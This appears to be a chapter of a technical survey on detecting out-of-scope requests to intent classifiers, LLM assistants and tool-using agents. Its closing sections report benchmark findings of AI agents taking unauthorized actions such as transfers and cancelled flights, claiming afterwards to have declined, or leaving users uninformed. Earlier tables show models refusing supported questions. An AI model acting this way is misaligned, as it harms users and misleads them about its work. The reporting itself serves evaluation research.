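Better encoders and more data could reduce all of these errors, but some disagreements about scope don't depend on the encoder. For example, all 3,080 test questions in BANKING77 are in scope for an assistant that supports all 77 intents. Zhang and colleagues' BANKING77-OOS removes 27 of those intents, so the 1,080 test questions about them become out of scope, although their wording is unchanged.

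A detector that uses only the text must classify each question the same way for both assistants. It will be wrong for one of the two assistants on each of those 1,080 questions, so it makes at least 1,080 errors in 6,160 decisions, or 17.5%. In general, if a share *q* of requests is in scope for one system but not the other, any such detector has an average error rate of at least *q*/2 across the two. Better language understanding does not lower this bound.

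Real detectors can do better because each one learns from its own system's training examples. The assistant with 77 intents was trained on questions about lost cards, but the other one was not. However, training examples show only what a system supports. If none of them mentions a transfer abroad, the bank may not offer such transfers, or the developers may not have thought to include an example. A detector trained only on those examples can't distinguish the two cases, so it has the same limit as one that uses only the text. The same problem arises when a citizen asks a public office to renew a document that another office handles.

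### Putting the definition in writing

Developers can write down what each intent covers and give that description to the detector along with the request. This answers the argument above, because the detector no longer sees only the utterance. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) defines the task this way. It writes the decision as a function *F*(*S*, *U*), where *S* is the developer's description of the assistant and *U* is the user's message, so the same message can be on-topic for one assistant and off-topic for another.

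A small model trained on pairs of scope descriptions and messages written by a language model reached 99% precision and 99% recall on 17,201 held-out pairs. Measuring how similar each message was to the description caught only 42% of the off-topic messages. But a typical off-topic message in this data is a request for a Python program sent to a healthcare policy assistant, so the result shows that a model can use a written scope to reject requests far outside it, but gives little evidence about out-of-scope requests close to it.

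In a November 2026 study, Copty and colleagues tested whether a language model could sort requests to 35 simulated agents into benign, out-of-scope, abusive and malicious. When the model was given only the request and its conversation, its F1 on the out-of-scope class was 2%. Adding the agent's configuration and the organization's policies raised this only to 8%. When another model first turned those documents into a structured profile of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks and limits, F1 rose to 76%. Most of the improvement came from requests that the classifier had previously labeled benign.

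The profile was written from the raw documents, so most of the relevant information must already have been available when F1 was 8%. The improvement came from stating the boundary explicitly. The size of the gain may not carry over to real systems, because the requests and policies were artificial. The model that wrote the profiles also appears to have screened the test requests, and those whose labels it rejected did not enter the benchmark.

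Written definitions also have to be clear about the cases that customers actually raise, and even HINT3's annotators often disagreed about those. The description "helps customers transfer money" doesn't specify whether transfers abroad are supported, so someone who knows which services the bank offers has to add that.

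## Language models that are told the scope in words

Given a written list of the intents an assistant supports, a large language model can decide whether a request fits one of them, without any training on those intents. Developers put the list and the request into a prompt and instruct the model to choose one intent or answer "none of these". When a bank adds a service to its assistant, for example, the developers add a line to the prompt instead of retraining a classifier.

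### What goes into the prompt

The shortest prompt lists only the names of the intents, which is called zero-shot classification. Developers can also add a description of each intent or some example requests, and a prompt with examples is called few-shot. The model can answer "none of these" without examples of out-of-scope requests because it has already learned what the words mean. A softmax classifier would need a threshold or an extra class to reject such requests.

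Developers who use a language model this way usually give up the score. The model returns only an answer, so if it accepts too many requests, they have no threshold to raise and must change the prompt's wording and test again.

An intent's name alone also leaves much of its scope unclear. A model given only the name "transfer money" will probably accept a request to send money abroad. The description "sends money to accounts in this country only" rules out such requests, which a list of purely domestic examples doesn't do.

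The model may also give an answer that isn't on the list. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT all 150 intents of CLINC150, and it returned neither a supported intent nor "unknown" for about 8.5% of the test queries. When the query was how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, it answered "math". A developer could count every such answer as a rejection, which would have been correct for this query. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) prevented the problem by presenting each intent as a tool, the format in which AI agents choose among the programs they can run. They added a tool called "fallback" and required the model to pick one of the tools.

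### ChatGPT and the length of the list

Wang and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on BANKING77 with half of the intents held out. Given only the names of the remaining intents, it rejected 22% of the out-of-scope questions. UniNL, a fine-tuned encoder that scores requests by their distance from their nearest neighbors, rejected 78%. On CLINC150, ChatGPT rejected 37% and UniNL rejected 80%.

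ChatGPT did much better when the list of supported intents was short. In a further test, Wang and colleagues kept the number of held-out intents at 20 and varied the number of supported ones. The table shows out-of-scope (OOS) recall.

| Supported intents | ChatGPT, names only | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 52% | 80% | 89% |
| 20 | 49% | 66% | 88% |
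| 30 | 31% | 48% | 78% |
| 40 | 32% | 33% | 77% |

When the list is longer, more supported questions resemble each unsupported one, which makes detection harder for any method. But UniNL lost only 14 points between the first row and the last, while ChatGPT with five examples lost 56.

With 40 intents, increasing the number of examples per intent from one to five raised in-scope accuracy from 77% to 87% but lowered out-of-scope recall from 46% to 33%. Given only the names of 20 intents, GPT-4 classified 88% of in-scope questions correctly and the weaker ChatGPT 75%, but both rejected only about half of the out-of-scope questions.

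Wang and colleagues also blame fine-grained labels for ChatGPT's errors, because it did worse on BANKING77, where every intent concerns banking, than on CLINC150, which covers ten domains. In one of their examples, a customer asks whether a top-up has been cancelled. The intent for that question was held out, and ChatGPT chose the intent for bank transfer top-up charges instead.

### Broad intents and live messages

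In October 2024, Arora, Jain and Merugu seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about labels. They wrote 20 narrow intents in two groups and merged random intents within a group to make broader ones, so that they could vary the breadth of the intents and the length of the list separately. The language models' AUROC fell as the intents became broader and as the list grew, and it fell more than that of a small fine-tuned sentence encoder. The language models' in-scope accuracy hardly changed with breadth.

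Wang and colleagues call labels fine-grained when they are close in meaning, so that an unsupported question may differ from a supported one in a single detail. Arora, Jain and Merugu instead varied how broad each label was. Almost any unsupported card problem seems to fit a broad label such as "card problems", whereas a narrow one such as "card hasn't arrived" is easier to check. Results from both studies favor short lists, but a bank with a fixed set of services can make its intents narrower only by making the list longer. Neither study shows whether narrow intents or a short list matters more in that case.

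Arora, Jain and Merugu then tested seven models from the Claude and Mistral families on six datasets, including the three live chatbots in HINT3. Each prompt contained a description of every intent and the training examples most similar to the request. Average out-of-scope recall ranged from 25% for Claude Instant to 64% for Mistral Large. The small encoder averaged 49% when it was also trained on examples labeled out of scope, which were made by removing keywords from supported requests or replacing them with random strings. Results differed greatly between datasets. Claude 3 Haiku rejected 96% of the out-of-scope messages on ALC, a shopping assistant with eight intents, but only 4% (two of 56) of those from the OADP question-and-answer forum.

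They responded by separating the choice of intent from the decision to reject. The model first has to pick a supported intent, with no option to reject. The system then compares the model's internal vector for the last token of a prompt containing the request with the corresponding vectors for the chosen intent's training examples. If the average similarity is too low, the system rejects the request. This is another distance-based detector, but it measures distance only from the chosen intent. The extra step added about 300 milliseconds on a single graphics processor.

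The next table shows what this did for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

| Dataset | OOS recall, one step | OOS recall, two steps | In-scope accuracy, one step | In-scope accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 46.5% | 71.5% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Curekart | 37.6% | 78.2% | 86.3% | 73.6% |
| Powerplay11 | 20.5% | 95.0% | 68.9% | 41.1% |

Overall accuracy on Powerplay11 rose from 36% to 78%, but rejecting everything would already have scored about 70% there.

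### Checking a small classifier's guess

In tests published in November 2025, Sali and Toraman used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They held out half of the intents in each dataset and kept at most ten test questions per intent. On BANKING77, they compared GPT-4o with a small classifier that had a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, and with three combinations of the two models.

| Method | In-scope F1 | OOS recall |
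|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with threshold | 92.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, names only | 77.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 90.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o, 45 examples per intent | 90.7% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o checks the classifier, balanced prompt | 93.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o checks the classifier, contrastive prompt | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o checks the classifier, skeptical prompt | 89.7% | 84.0% |

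Adding ten examples per intent raised GPT-4o's F1 on supported questions by 13 points and lowered its out-of-scope recall by 11. It rejected fewer questions, but its recall and F1 on the out-of-scope class imply that the precision of those rejections rose from about 78% to 92%. These precision figures are estimates, and the published results contain at least one inconsistency, because the small classifier's recall of 42.5% is incompatible with its reported F1 of 61.1% on the same class.

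On CLINC150, however, examples raised OOS recall from 82.9% to 87.1%. BANKING77's overlapping labels may explain the difference, since a model that follows its examples closely will accept a held-out question that means the same as one of them. Sali and Toraman also suspect that the dataset's labels are the cause.

In the last three rows of the table, GPT-4o has a narrower task. The small classifier first picks a supported intent for every question. GPT-4o then receives that intent's name and up to 45 of its examples, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the question belongs to that intent. If the answer is "no", the system rejects the question. The prompt is also much shorter, since a prompt covering all 38 supported intents with 45 examples each would contain 1,710 example questions.

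The prompt has three versions. The balanced one gives neutral instructions. The skeptical one instructs the model to look for subtle differences, and one of its examples is a request to book a cab, which doesn't belong to an intent for booking flights. The contrastive one adds counterexamples from the intents the classifier ranked second and third.

On BANKING77, the skeptical prompt had by far the highest recall, but its in-scope F1 was about three points lower than the balanced prompt's. On CLINC150, the balanced prompt caught 96.8% of unsupported queries. The skeptical prompt raised this to 99.4% but lowered in-scope F1 from 95.8% to 90.5%. On three datasets from Sali and Toraman's company, covering banking, insurance and telecommunications, the contrastive prompt had the highest F1 on the out-of-scope class, at about 88% each time. A developer would therefore need some out-of-scope requests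 to choose a prompt, as they would to tune a threshold.

The table doesn't show one weakness of checking. If the classifier assigns a supported question to the wrong intent, GPT-4o may correctly answer "no". The check can't supply the right intent, so the system then rejects a question it could have served.

Asking models only to check the classifier's guess, instead of choosing from the whole list of intents, helped weaker models most. On CLINC150 with ten examples per intent, Llama 3.1 70B rejected 56.8% of unsupported queries when choosing from the list and 95.1% when checking the guess with the balanced prompt. GPT-4o improved from 87.1% to 96.8%. Checking also reduced the effect of a long list. When the number of supported intents rose from 37 to 112, GPT-4o's OOS recall fell from 91.0% to 78.1% when choosing from the list but only from 97.9% to 94.9% when checking.

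Scores also rose sharply between model generations. Given only the intent names, and with half of BANKING77's intents held out, GPT-4o had an F1 of 71.6% on the out-of-scope class, compared with 33.8% for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Sali and Toraman caution that the prompts and the choice of held-out intents differed.

### How the wording changes the answer

In *Prompting for the Unknown* (2026), Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt compared two kinds of prompt. With an implicit prompt, the model names the intent a request belongs to, or answers "unknown" if it is unsure. With an explicit prompt, the model decides whether the request is an outlier, then classifies the remaining requests using a separate prompt. They tested both on four open models and three datasets, with 20% of the intents unknown.

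Explicit prompts, which ask about outliers, gave higher recall, while implicit prompts, which offer "unknown" as one of several possible answers, gave higher precision. Grote and colleagues suggest that asking about outliers makes a model more likely to find one. Choosing between the prompts is therefore somewhat like setting a threshold that has only two possible values. Grote and colleagues also added examples of unknown requests to some prompts, but their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this helped the explicit version.

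Both kinds of prompt included only the five training examples most similar to the request, not the full list of intents. The model could therefore compare the request with those examples, but not with everything the system supports.

Asking a model to give a reason before its answer can make detection worse. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 70B in their 2024 tests, out-of-scope recall fell from 49% to 42%. They attribute the drop to the model relying more on its general knowledge where it conflicted with the bank's definitions of its intents.

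Grote and colleagues also checked whether language models and small classifiers miss the same requests. They took one majority vote among the four language models, given the implicit prompt, and another among three small classifiers trained on five examples per intent. The table shows how often each vote recognized an unknown request.

| | Language models right | Language models wrong |
|---|---|---|
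| Small classifiers right | 19.4% | 18.6% |
| Small classifiers wrong | 22.6% | 39.4% |

The language models' vote caught 42% of unknown requests and the small classifiers' vote caught 38%, but at least one of the two caught 61%. Rejecting a request whenever either vote rejects it would therefore raise recall to 61%, but it would also reject more supported requests. Grote and colleagues did not test this combination.

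### Sending only the doubtful requests

Running a large model on every message is slow and expensive. In 2024 tests by Arora, Jain and Merugu, Claude 3 Haiku took 1.7 seconds per request, while the small encoder took 0.03 seconds. They therefore sent a request to the language model only when the encoder's predictions varied across repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout. They report performance within about 2% of the language model's at roughly half the time per request, excluding the OADP dataset, whose test messages came from a different source than its training data. With all six datasets included, the gap was about 4%.

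*UDRIL*, the system that Zaera and colleagues described in July 2025, replaces the repeated runs with a single measurement. A small classifier based on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, first ranks the supported intents. The system then approximates the new request's embedding as a combination of typical embeddings, which a clustering method learned from the training data. The reconstruction error is the part of the request's embedding that this combination doesn't reproduce.

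Suppose the typical embeddings are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A request at (0.6, 0.8, 0) is an exact combination of the two, so its error is zero. For a request at (0.6, 0, 0.8), the closest combination is (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8. The second request stands out because it lies partly in a direction in which supported requests don't vary, much as it would under Mahalanobis distance. If the error is below a threshold, the system keeps the classifier's answer. Otherwise it sends the request to a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

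The language model receives descriptions of the classifier's three highest-ranked intents and chooses one of them or "out of scope". Zaera and colleagues trained it using only supported requests, five per intent, and made two training examples from each. In the first, the candidates came from the classifier, and the right answer was the request's own intent. In the second, they drew three candidates at random from the remaining intents, so the right answer was "out of scope".

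The model learns to compare a request with the descriptions it is given instead of memorizing one list. Zaera and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on the descriptions for Curekart, the supplement seller, did about as well on the other two HINT3 chatbots as models trained on their own descriptions. Their company could therefore add or change intents without retraining. But the random negatives are probably too easy. A request about a late card is obviously unrelated to most of a bank's intents, whereas in use the model is shown an unsupported request alongside the three supported intents that the classifier ranks highest.

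The next table compares UDRIL's most generous routing setting with the two-step method of Arora, Jain and Merugu.

| Dataset | In-scope accuracy, UDRIL | In-scope accuracy, two-step | OOS recall, UDRIL | OOS recall, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 75.9% | 76.7% | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| Curekart | 83.0% | 73.6% | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| Powerplay11 | 55.7% | 41.1% | 74.8% | 95.0% |

UDRIL's average F1 on the three was 76%, compared with 75% for both the two-step method and Claude 3 Haiku on its own. The same system with an unmodified Llama model instead of the fine-tuned one averaged only 63%.

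Zaera and colleagues argue that UDRIL saves money because the small classifier handles the clear cases. The evidence for this is stronger on their own data than on the public chatbots. On messages from their deployed system, F1 was 85.2% when the fewest messages were sent to the language model, and 85.7% at best. On the public chatbots, sending the fewest messages gave an average F1 of 72%, below Claude 3 Haiku. The system can't reject a request that never reaches the language model, and at that setting only 70% of Curekart's out-of-scope messages reached it, so out-of-scope recall on Curekart could not exceed 70%. They give no response times or prices, so the size of the saving is unknown.

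*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a system that also routes uncertain utterances to a language model, but first shortens the list of intents to the top-ranked ones whose probabilities add up to at least 85%. On the hospital conversations, the average time per utterance was 4.0 seconds with Llama 3 70B alone and 2.2 seconds with the combined system.

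With a version of DeepSeek-R1 as the language model, the combination raised F1 on the hospital set's out-of-scope class from 36% to 45%, but lowered it on the television dialogue from 35% to 29%. BERT alone scored 49% on the dialogue. People scored only 63%, so the dialogue itself accounts for much of the difficulty. *On Collaborating Small and Large Models For Few-shot Intent Detection* (Chen and Wang, 2025) describes a related system in which a small model also proposes candidates with estimates of uncertainty. A language model with fuller descriptions of the intents then chooses one or rejects the request.

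### Assistants confined by a system prompt

Many assistants have no separate classifier. Their developers describe the assistant's job to a general-purpose language model in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The same model has to detect out-of-scope requests and decline them, even though it could often answer them well.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 such assistants, including one for banking and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, and how to reply to an out-of-scope request, with examples of correct refusals. The researchers measured how many of 50 in-scope questions each assistant accepted and how many of 3,351 plain off-topic questions it refused. The table gives averages over the 21 assistants for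 English questions.

| Model | Supported questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |
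| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

The best models of 2025 rarely accepted out-of-scope questions or refused in-scope ones. Some of the others accepted almost everything, and Mistral 24B and GPT-4o mini refused more than a quarter of the questions they should have answered. The 12 open models in Lei and colleagues' main comparison missed 30% of plain off-topic questions on average. Lei and colleagues report an average of 12% for models in general, but that figure matches the average for just three large models.

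The off-topic questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects. An algebra problem is far out of scope for a banking assistant, so a refusal rate of 99% doesn't show that the model would refuse a request for a type of loan the bank doesn't offer. Most models in *OffTopicEval* also refused far fewer questions when the researchers disguised them as part of the assistant's job.

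Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without a mode in which the model reasons before answering, and the effects were again uneven. The models refused an average of 70% of plain off-topic questions without this mode and 50% with it. The 32B model's refusal rate fell from 97% to 38%, but the 30B model's rose from 82% to 99.5%.

Adding an instruction after the user's message to focus on the system prompt can help a model refuse off-topic questions, but it can also make the model reject supported ones. When Lei and colleagues added such a reminder, Llama 3.3 70B's refusal of plain off-topic questions rose from 70% to 98%, and it still accepted 98% of supported questions. However, Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of supported questions fell from 74% to 37%. Developers therefore need to test the instruction on the model they use, with both off-topic and supported questions.

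### Routing between several assistants

A company with several specialized assistants has to decide which of them, if any, should receive a request. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) tested small classifiers and language models on this task, with assistants for law, finance and health care. The classifiers trained on about 9,600 questions per subject, while the language models had only a prompt.

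| Router | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope requests rejected | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 88.0% | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 87.9% | 667 ms |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 47 ms |
| WideMLP | 84.5% | 91.3% | 4 ms |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 99.9% | 19.8% | 3 ms |

Šléher and colleagues conclude that WideMLP, a simple network that uses the words in a question but ignores their order, offers the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. But it wrongly rejected or misdirected about 15% of supported questions, compared with about 4% for the two best language models. Fine-tuned BERT accepted most of the questions it should have rejected, even with a threshold of 0.99.

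Five of the seven out-of-scope collections consist of toxic or hateful text, two of them in Danish and Slovak. The average therefore mostly measures whether a router rejects abuse rather than whether it recognizes an ordinary unsupported request. On 128 questions about machine learning, GPT-4o mini rejected 45% and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 46%, while WideMLP rejected 94%. Šléher and colleagues suggest that the language models struggle with harmless questions outside the three subjects. But both models rejected about 91% of a collection of general web questions, which were also mostly harmless. The models may have treated questions about data and prediction as part of finance.

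### Reading the model's internal activity

A provider can also check a request by examining the language model's internal activity, without prompting the model to classify it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (May 2026) does this with two Gemma 2 models, which process text in a series of layers. At each layer, a separate network called a sparse autoencoder converts the model's internal activity into about 16,000 features, most of them inactive. Many of the features correspond to recognizable concepts.

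The method keeps the ten strongest features at each layer, after removing very common ones. From supported texts alone, it estimates the probability *P*(*v* | *u*) that feature *u* at one layer leads to feature *v* at the next. For a new request, *u* runs over its ten features at one layer and *v* over its ten at the next, which makes 100 pairs. The score for that step is the average over the pairs:

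$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{u,\,v}\log\frac{1}{P(v \mid u)}$$

A transition with a probability of 5% adds 3.0 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01% adds 9.2. The system averages the scores over the layers, and a high average suggests that the request is out of scope.

The method worked well on texts whose subjects were far from the supported ones. With newsgroup posts as the supported texts, its AUROC was between 92% and 99% for four other kinds of text, including film reviews. A rival method reached at least 99% on all four by comparing the probability that a fine-tuned model gives a text with the probability that the original model gives it.

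On CLINC150, AUROC was only 74% with the smaller Gemma model and 84% with the larger. The paper attributes this to the features being coarser than the intents, so that many different intents activate the same features. The method also treats all 150 intents as a single domain, which covers so many subjects that an unsupported request can easily follow familiar transitions. By comparison, the largest softmax probability from a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 97.1% in tests by Podolskiy and colleagues.

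## When an unfamiliar request is treated as the nearest known one

Every detector described so far accepts some unsupported requests. The rest of the system then acts on an intent label with no sign that it is wrong.

### What follows a false acceptance

Suppose a customer writes "send 500 euros to my sister in Lisbon" to the bank assistant. The bank doesn't send money abroad, but the classifier assigns the message to "transfer money" with a probability of 98.7%, as in the earlier example. The assistant starts its transfer procedure and asks for the sister's account number. It then treats each message as an answer to its last question. The customer types a Portuguese account number, and the assistant replies that the format is invalid. The customer asks whether it matters that the account is in Portugal, and the assistant tries to parse that as an account number too. After two more attempts,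 the customer gives up.

The mistake could even send money to the wrong account. If the customer's saved payees include an old domestic account in her sister's name, the assistant may suggest it, and she may confirm it if she is in a hurry.

The log contains a confident match with "transfer money" followed by several invalid account numbers. A developer who reads it could reasonably conclude that customers need help typing account numbers. The customer also counts as a success in the containment rate. If the developers later train the classifier on logged messages labeled with its own predictions, her message becomes an example of a supported transfer. The next version will probably accept similar requests with more confidence.

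The out-of-scope requests that a classifier wrongly accepts are mostly similar to supported intents. In tests by Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, RoBERTa detected 78.4% of near out-of-scope requests to a banking assistant and 97.0% of far ones. If customers sent 500 of each, the assistant would wrongly accept 108 near requests and 15 far ones, so 88% of the wrongly accepted requests would be near. Developers who look for new services only among rejected messages will therefore underestimate demand for services similar to those they already offer. To find the rest, they would also have to read a sample of accepted conversations.

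Scores on benchmarks like CLINC150 and BANKING77 count false acceptances but not their consequences, such as a customer's lost time or a misdirected payment. They therefore don't measure how much harm a given error rate does to the users of a live system.

### Inference from an incomplete list of goals

The same error can occur in any program that works out what a person wants by comparing a fixed list of possible goals. Bayesian inference gives each goal *g<sub>i</sub>* a probability after the program observes some behavior *u*, such as a message:

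$$P(g_i \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g_i)\,P(g_i)}{\sum_j P(u \mid g_j)\,P(g_j)}$$

Here *P*(*g<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of the goal before the message arrives, and *P*(*u* | *g<sub>i</sub>*), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would send that message. The denominator adds up the product of these two probabilities for every goal on the list, so the final probabilities total 100% even if the person's real goal is not on the list.

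Suppose a program considers only two goals, both equally common, and a message has a likelihood of one in a million under the first and one in a hundred million under the second. The first goal gets a probability of 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%, though neither goal explains the message. If the next message has the same likelihoods, the probability rises to 99.99%. More messages like these keep raising the probability of the wrong goal, because the program only compares the two goals with each other. Softmax likewise compares only the known classes when it turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

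To detect that a user's goal is missing from its list, a program must compare how likely the message is under the known goals with how likely it would be if the person wanted something else. A low likelihood under the known goals isn't enough, because people can phrase a request for a transfer in so many ways that any particular dozen-word sentence, even an ordinary one, is very improbable.

Developers can add "something else" to the list as another goal, but its likelihood is hard to set because it covers every goal they didn't think of. The table continues the example with a single message, where "something else" has a prior probability of 1% and the two listed goals have 49.5% each.

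| Likelihood of the message under "something else" | Probability of the first goal | Probability of "something else" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 2% |

The first and last rows lead to opposite conclusions, although the message and the listed goals are the same in every row. Choosing the likelihood is much like choosing a rejection threshold, and it is just as hard without examples of out-of-scope requests.

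### Measuring how well the best goal fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem with a robot arm that learns people's preferences. A person shows the arm how to carry a cup of coffee to a table. The robot considers three things the person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Its hypothesis space, or list of possible goals, contains 19 ways of weighting these three. None of them accounts for a person who wants to keep the cup away from their own body.

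Each goal *θ* assigns a cost *C<sub>θ</sub>* to every movement, and people tend to choose movements with low costs:

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(u')}}$$

The sum runs over a sample of 1,500 alternative movements. *β* sets how closely people are expected to follow their goals. At *β* = 0 they move at random, and at high values they nearly always choose the movement that best serves their goal. Earlier methods usually fixed *β* in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with the goal, so that *β* measures how well each goal explains what the person did.

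Suppose a person has two possible goals and three possible movements. The first two movements carry no penalty under either goal, and the third carries a penalty of 2 under goal A and 3 under goal B. The person makes the third. If *β* is fixed at 5, the likelihood of this choice is about 1 in 44,000 under A and 1 in 6.5 million under B, so the robot assigns A a probability of 99.3%. If *β* can also be 0, which means the person moves at random, the likelihood at that value is 1 in 3 under either goal. This is far higher, so almost all the probability shifts to *β* = 0, and the two goals go back to 50% each.

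When the most likely *β* is low for every goal, the robot can ask the person what they want or ignore the demonstration. Twelve people gave demonstrations in which they kept a cup away from a laptop, a goal on the robot's list, and ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in that goal. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal not on the list, the robot correctly had low confidence in all 19 goals.

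The method failed when an unlisted goal led to much the same movement as a listed one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept the cup well away from the laptop, and the robot became highly confident that they cared about the laptop. This is similar to a near out-of-scope request. A listed goal fits the behavior well, so a measure of fit can't reveal the mistake.

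The opposite error also occurred when the goal was to keep the cup close to the table. By the robot's measure, the best movement was to lower the cup at once and slide it along just above the surface, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore didn't clearly identify the goal, although it was on the list. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified it correctly.

In a second set of experiments, people pushed the arm while it was moving, and Bobu and colleagues gave "something else" its own likelihood. They assumed that a push unrelated to any listed goal would change the robot's measurements of the movement only by random amounts:

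$$P(\Phi \mid \text{unexplained}) = \left(\frac{\nu}{\pi}\right)^{k/2} e^{-\nu \lVert \Phi - \Phi_R \rVert^2}$$

Here Φ describes the movement after the push, Φ<sub>*R*</sub> describes the movement the robot had planned, *k* is the number of dimensions, and *ν* sets how small the random changes should be. With one dimension and a push that changes the measurement by 1, the formula gives 0.06 when *ν* is 0.01, 0.24 when it is 0.5, and 0.00008 when it is 10. At either extreme of *ν*, "something else" becomes so unlikely that the robot treats every push as evidence for a listed goal. The researchers therefore tuned the method on pushes already known to come from a person whose goal was or wasn't on the list. Developers of an intent classifier would need labeled out-of-scope requests to tune it in the same way.

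They then compared this robot with one that learned from every push, again with 12 participants. When the person's goal was on the list, the two robots did about equally well. When it wasn't, the robot that estimated fit came significantly closer to the desired movement. Participants also reported fewer corrections that spoiled something the robot was already doing right, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for understanding what they wanted or completing the task. Recognizing that a goal is missing prevents some damage but doesn't give the person what they asked for. The study is direct evidence of how the error affects people, but it was a small laboratory study of people moving a cup, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a bank's customers.

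Bobu and colleagues add that a longer or more flexible list of goals makes detection harder, since some goal on it will fit almost any single action. They solve this by collecting more varied demonstrations until no wrong goal fits them all, but a chat assistant often has to decide after one short message.

### Agents with no suitable tool

A false acceptance can have more serious consequences when an assistant acts through tools, for example to send an email or transfer money. The assistant then uses the available tools for a task they can't properly do.

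In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents recognize when they should not act. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, but the agent should complete one and either decline the other or ask about it. An agent passes only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

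The researchers tested 17 models available by May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but only 59.1% of those they should have declined.

Of the eight categories, "insufficient tools" is the closest to an out-of-scope request. Both tasks in a pair have the same instructions, but in one the agent lacks a tool it needs and has no substitute. For example, an agent has to verify that a resource is available and then request it for a region, but the verification tool is missing. The table shows results for seven of the models. Among pairs in which the model succeeded with all the tools, the middle column gives the share in which it also declined when one was missing.

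| Model | Insufficient tools: pairs passed | Declined, if it could do the full task | All categories: pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 100% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 57.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 46.4% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 47.5% | 33.0% |

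The tools category was the easiest, with an average of 67% over all 17 models, and conflicting evidence was the hardest, with an average of 28%. An agent can compare the steps of a task with a written list of its tools before it starts, much as a language model can compare a request with a written scope. The tools category has only 34 pairs, so each one counts for about three percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

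### Acting first and declining afterward

An agent's final message doesn't always match what it did, so Liu and colleagues checked both the message and the record of tool calls in every task that required restraint. In 59.9% of runs, the agent declined and took no critical action. In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting. In 17.8%, it didn't act but also didn't tell the user, who might assume the job was done.

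In the remaining 2.6% of runs, or 115, the agent ended by saying it had declined after it had already taken a critical action. The share works out to roughly 4% on tasks meant to change something, such as sending a payment. On these tasks it was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. In one case, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveler without a flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also made unauthorized transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

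The order of steps partly explains such cases. The first step of a plan often matches an available tool perfectly, and the agent discovers only later that the whole request is impossible. But agents also ignored problems they had already encountered. In the categories where a problem appears only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had received a tool result that showed the problem.

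The models were also no more careful when an action would have consequences. Among pairs whose first task they could do, they correctly declined the second in 57.2% of cases when the task involved changing something and 58.6% when it only involved reporting information. The environments were simulated, and another model judged the agents' messages, though it agreed with human reviewers about 98% of the time.

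### Other tests of when to use a tool

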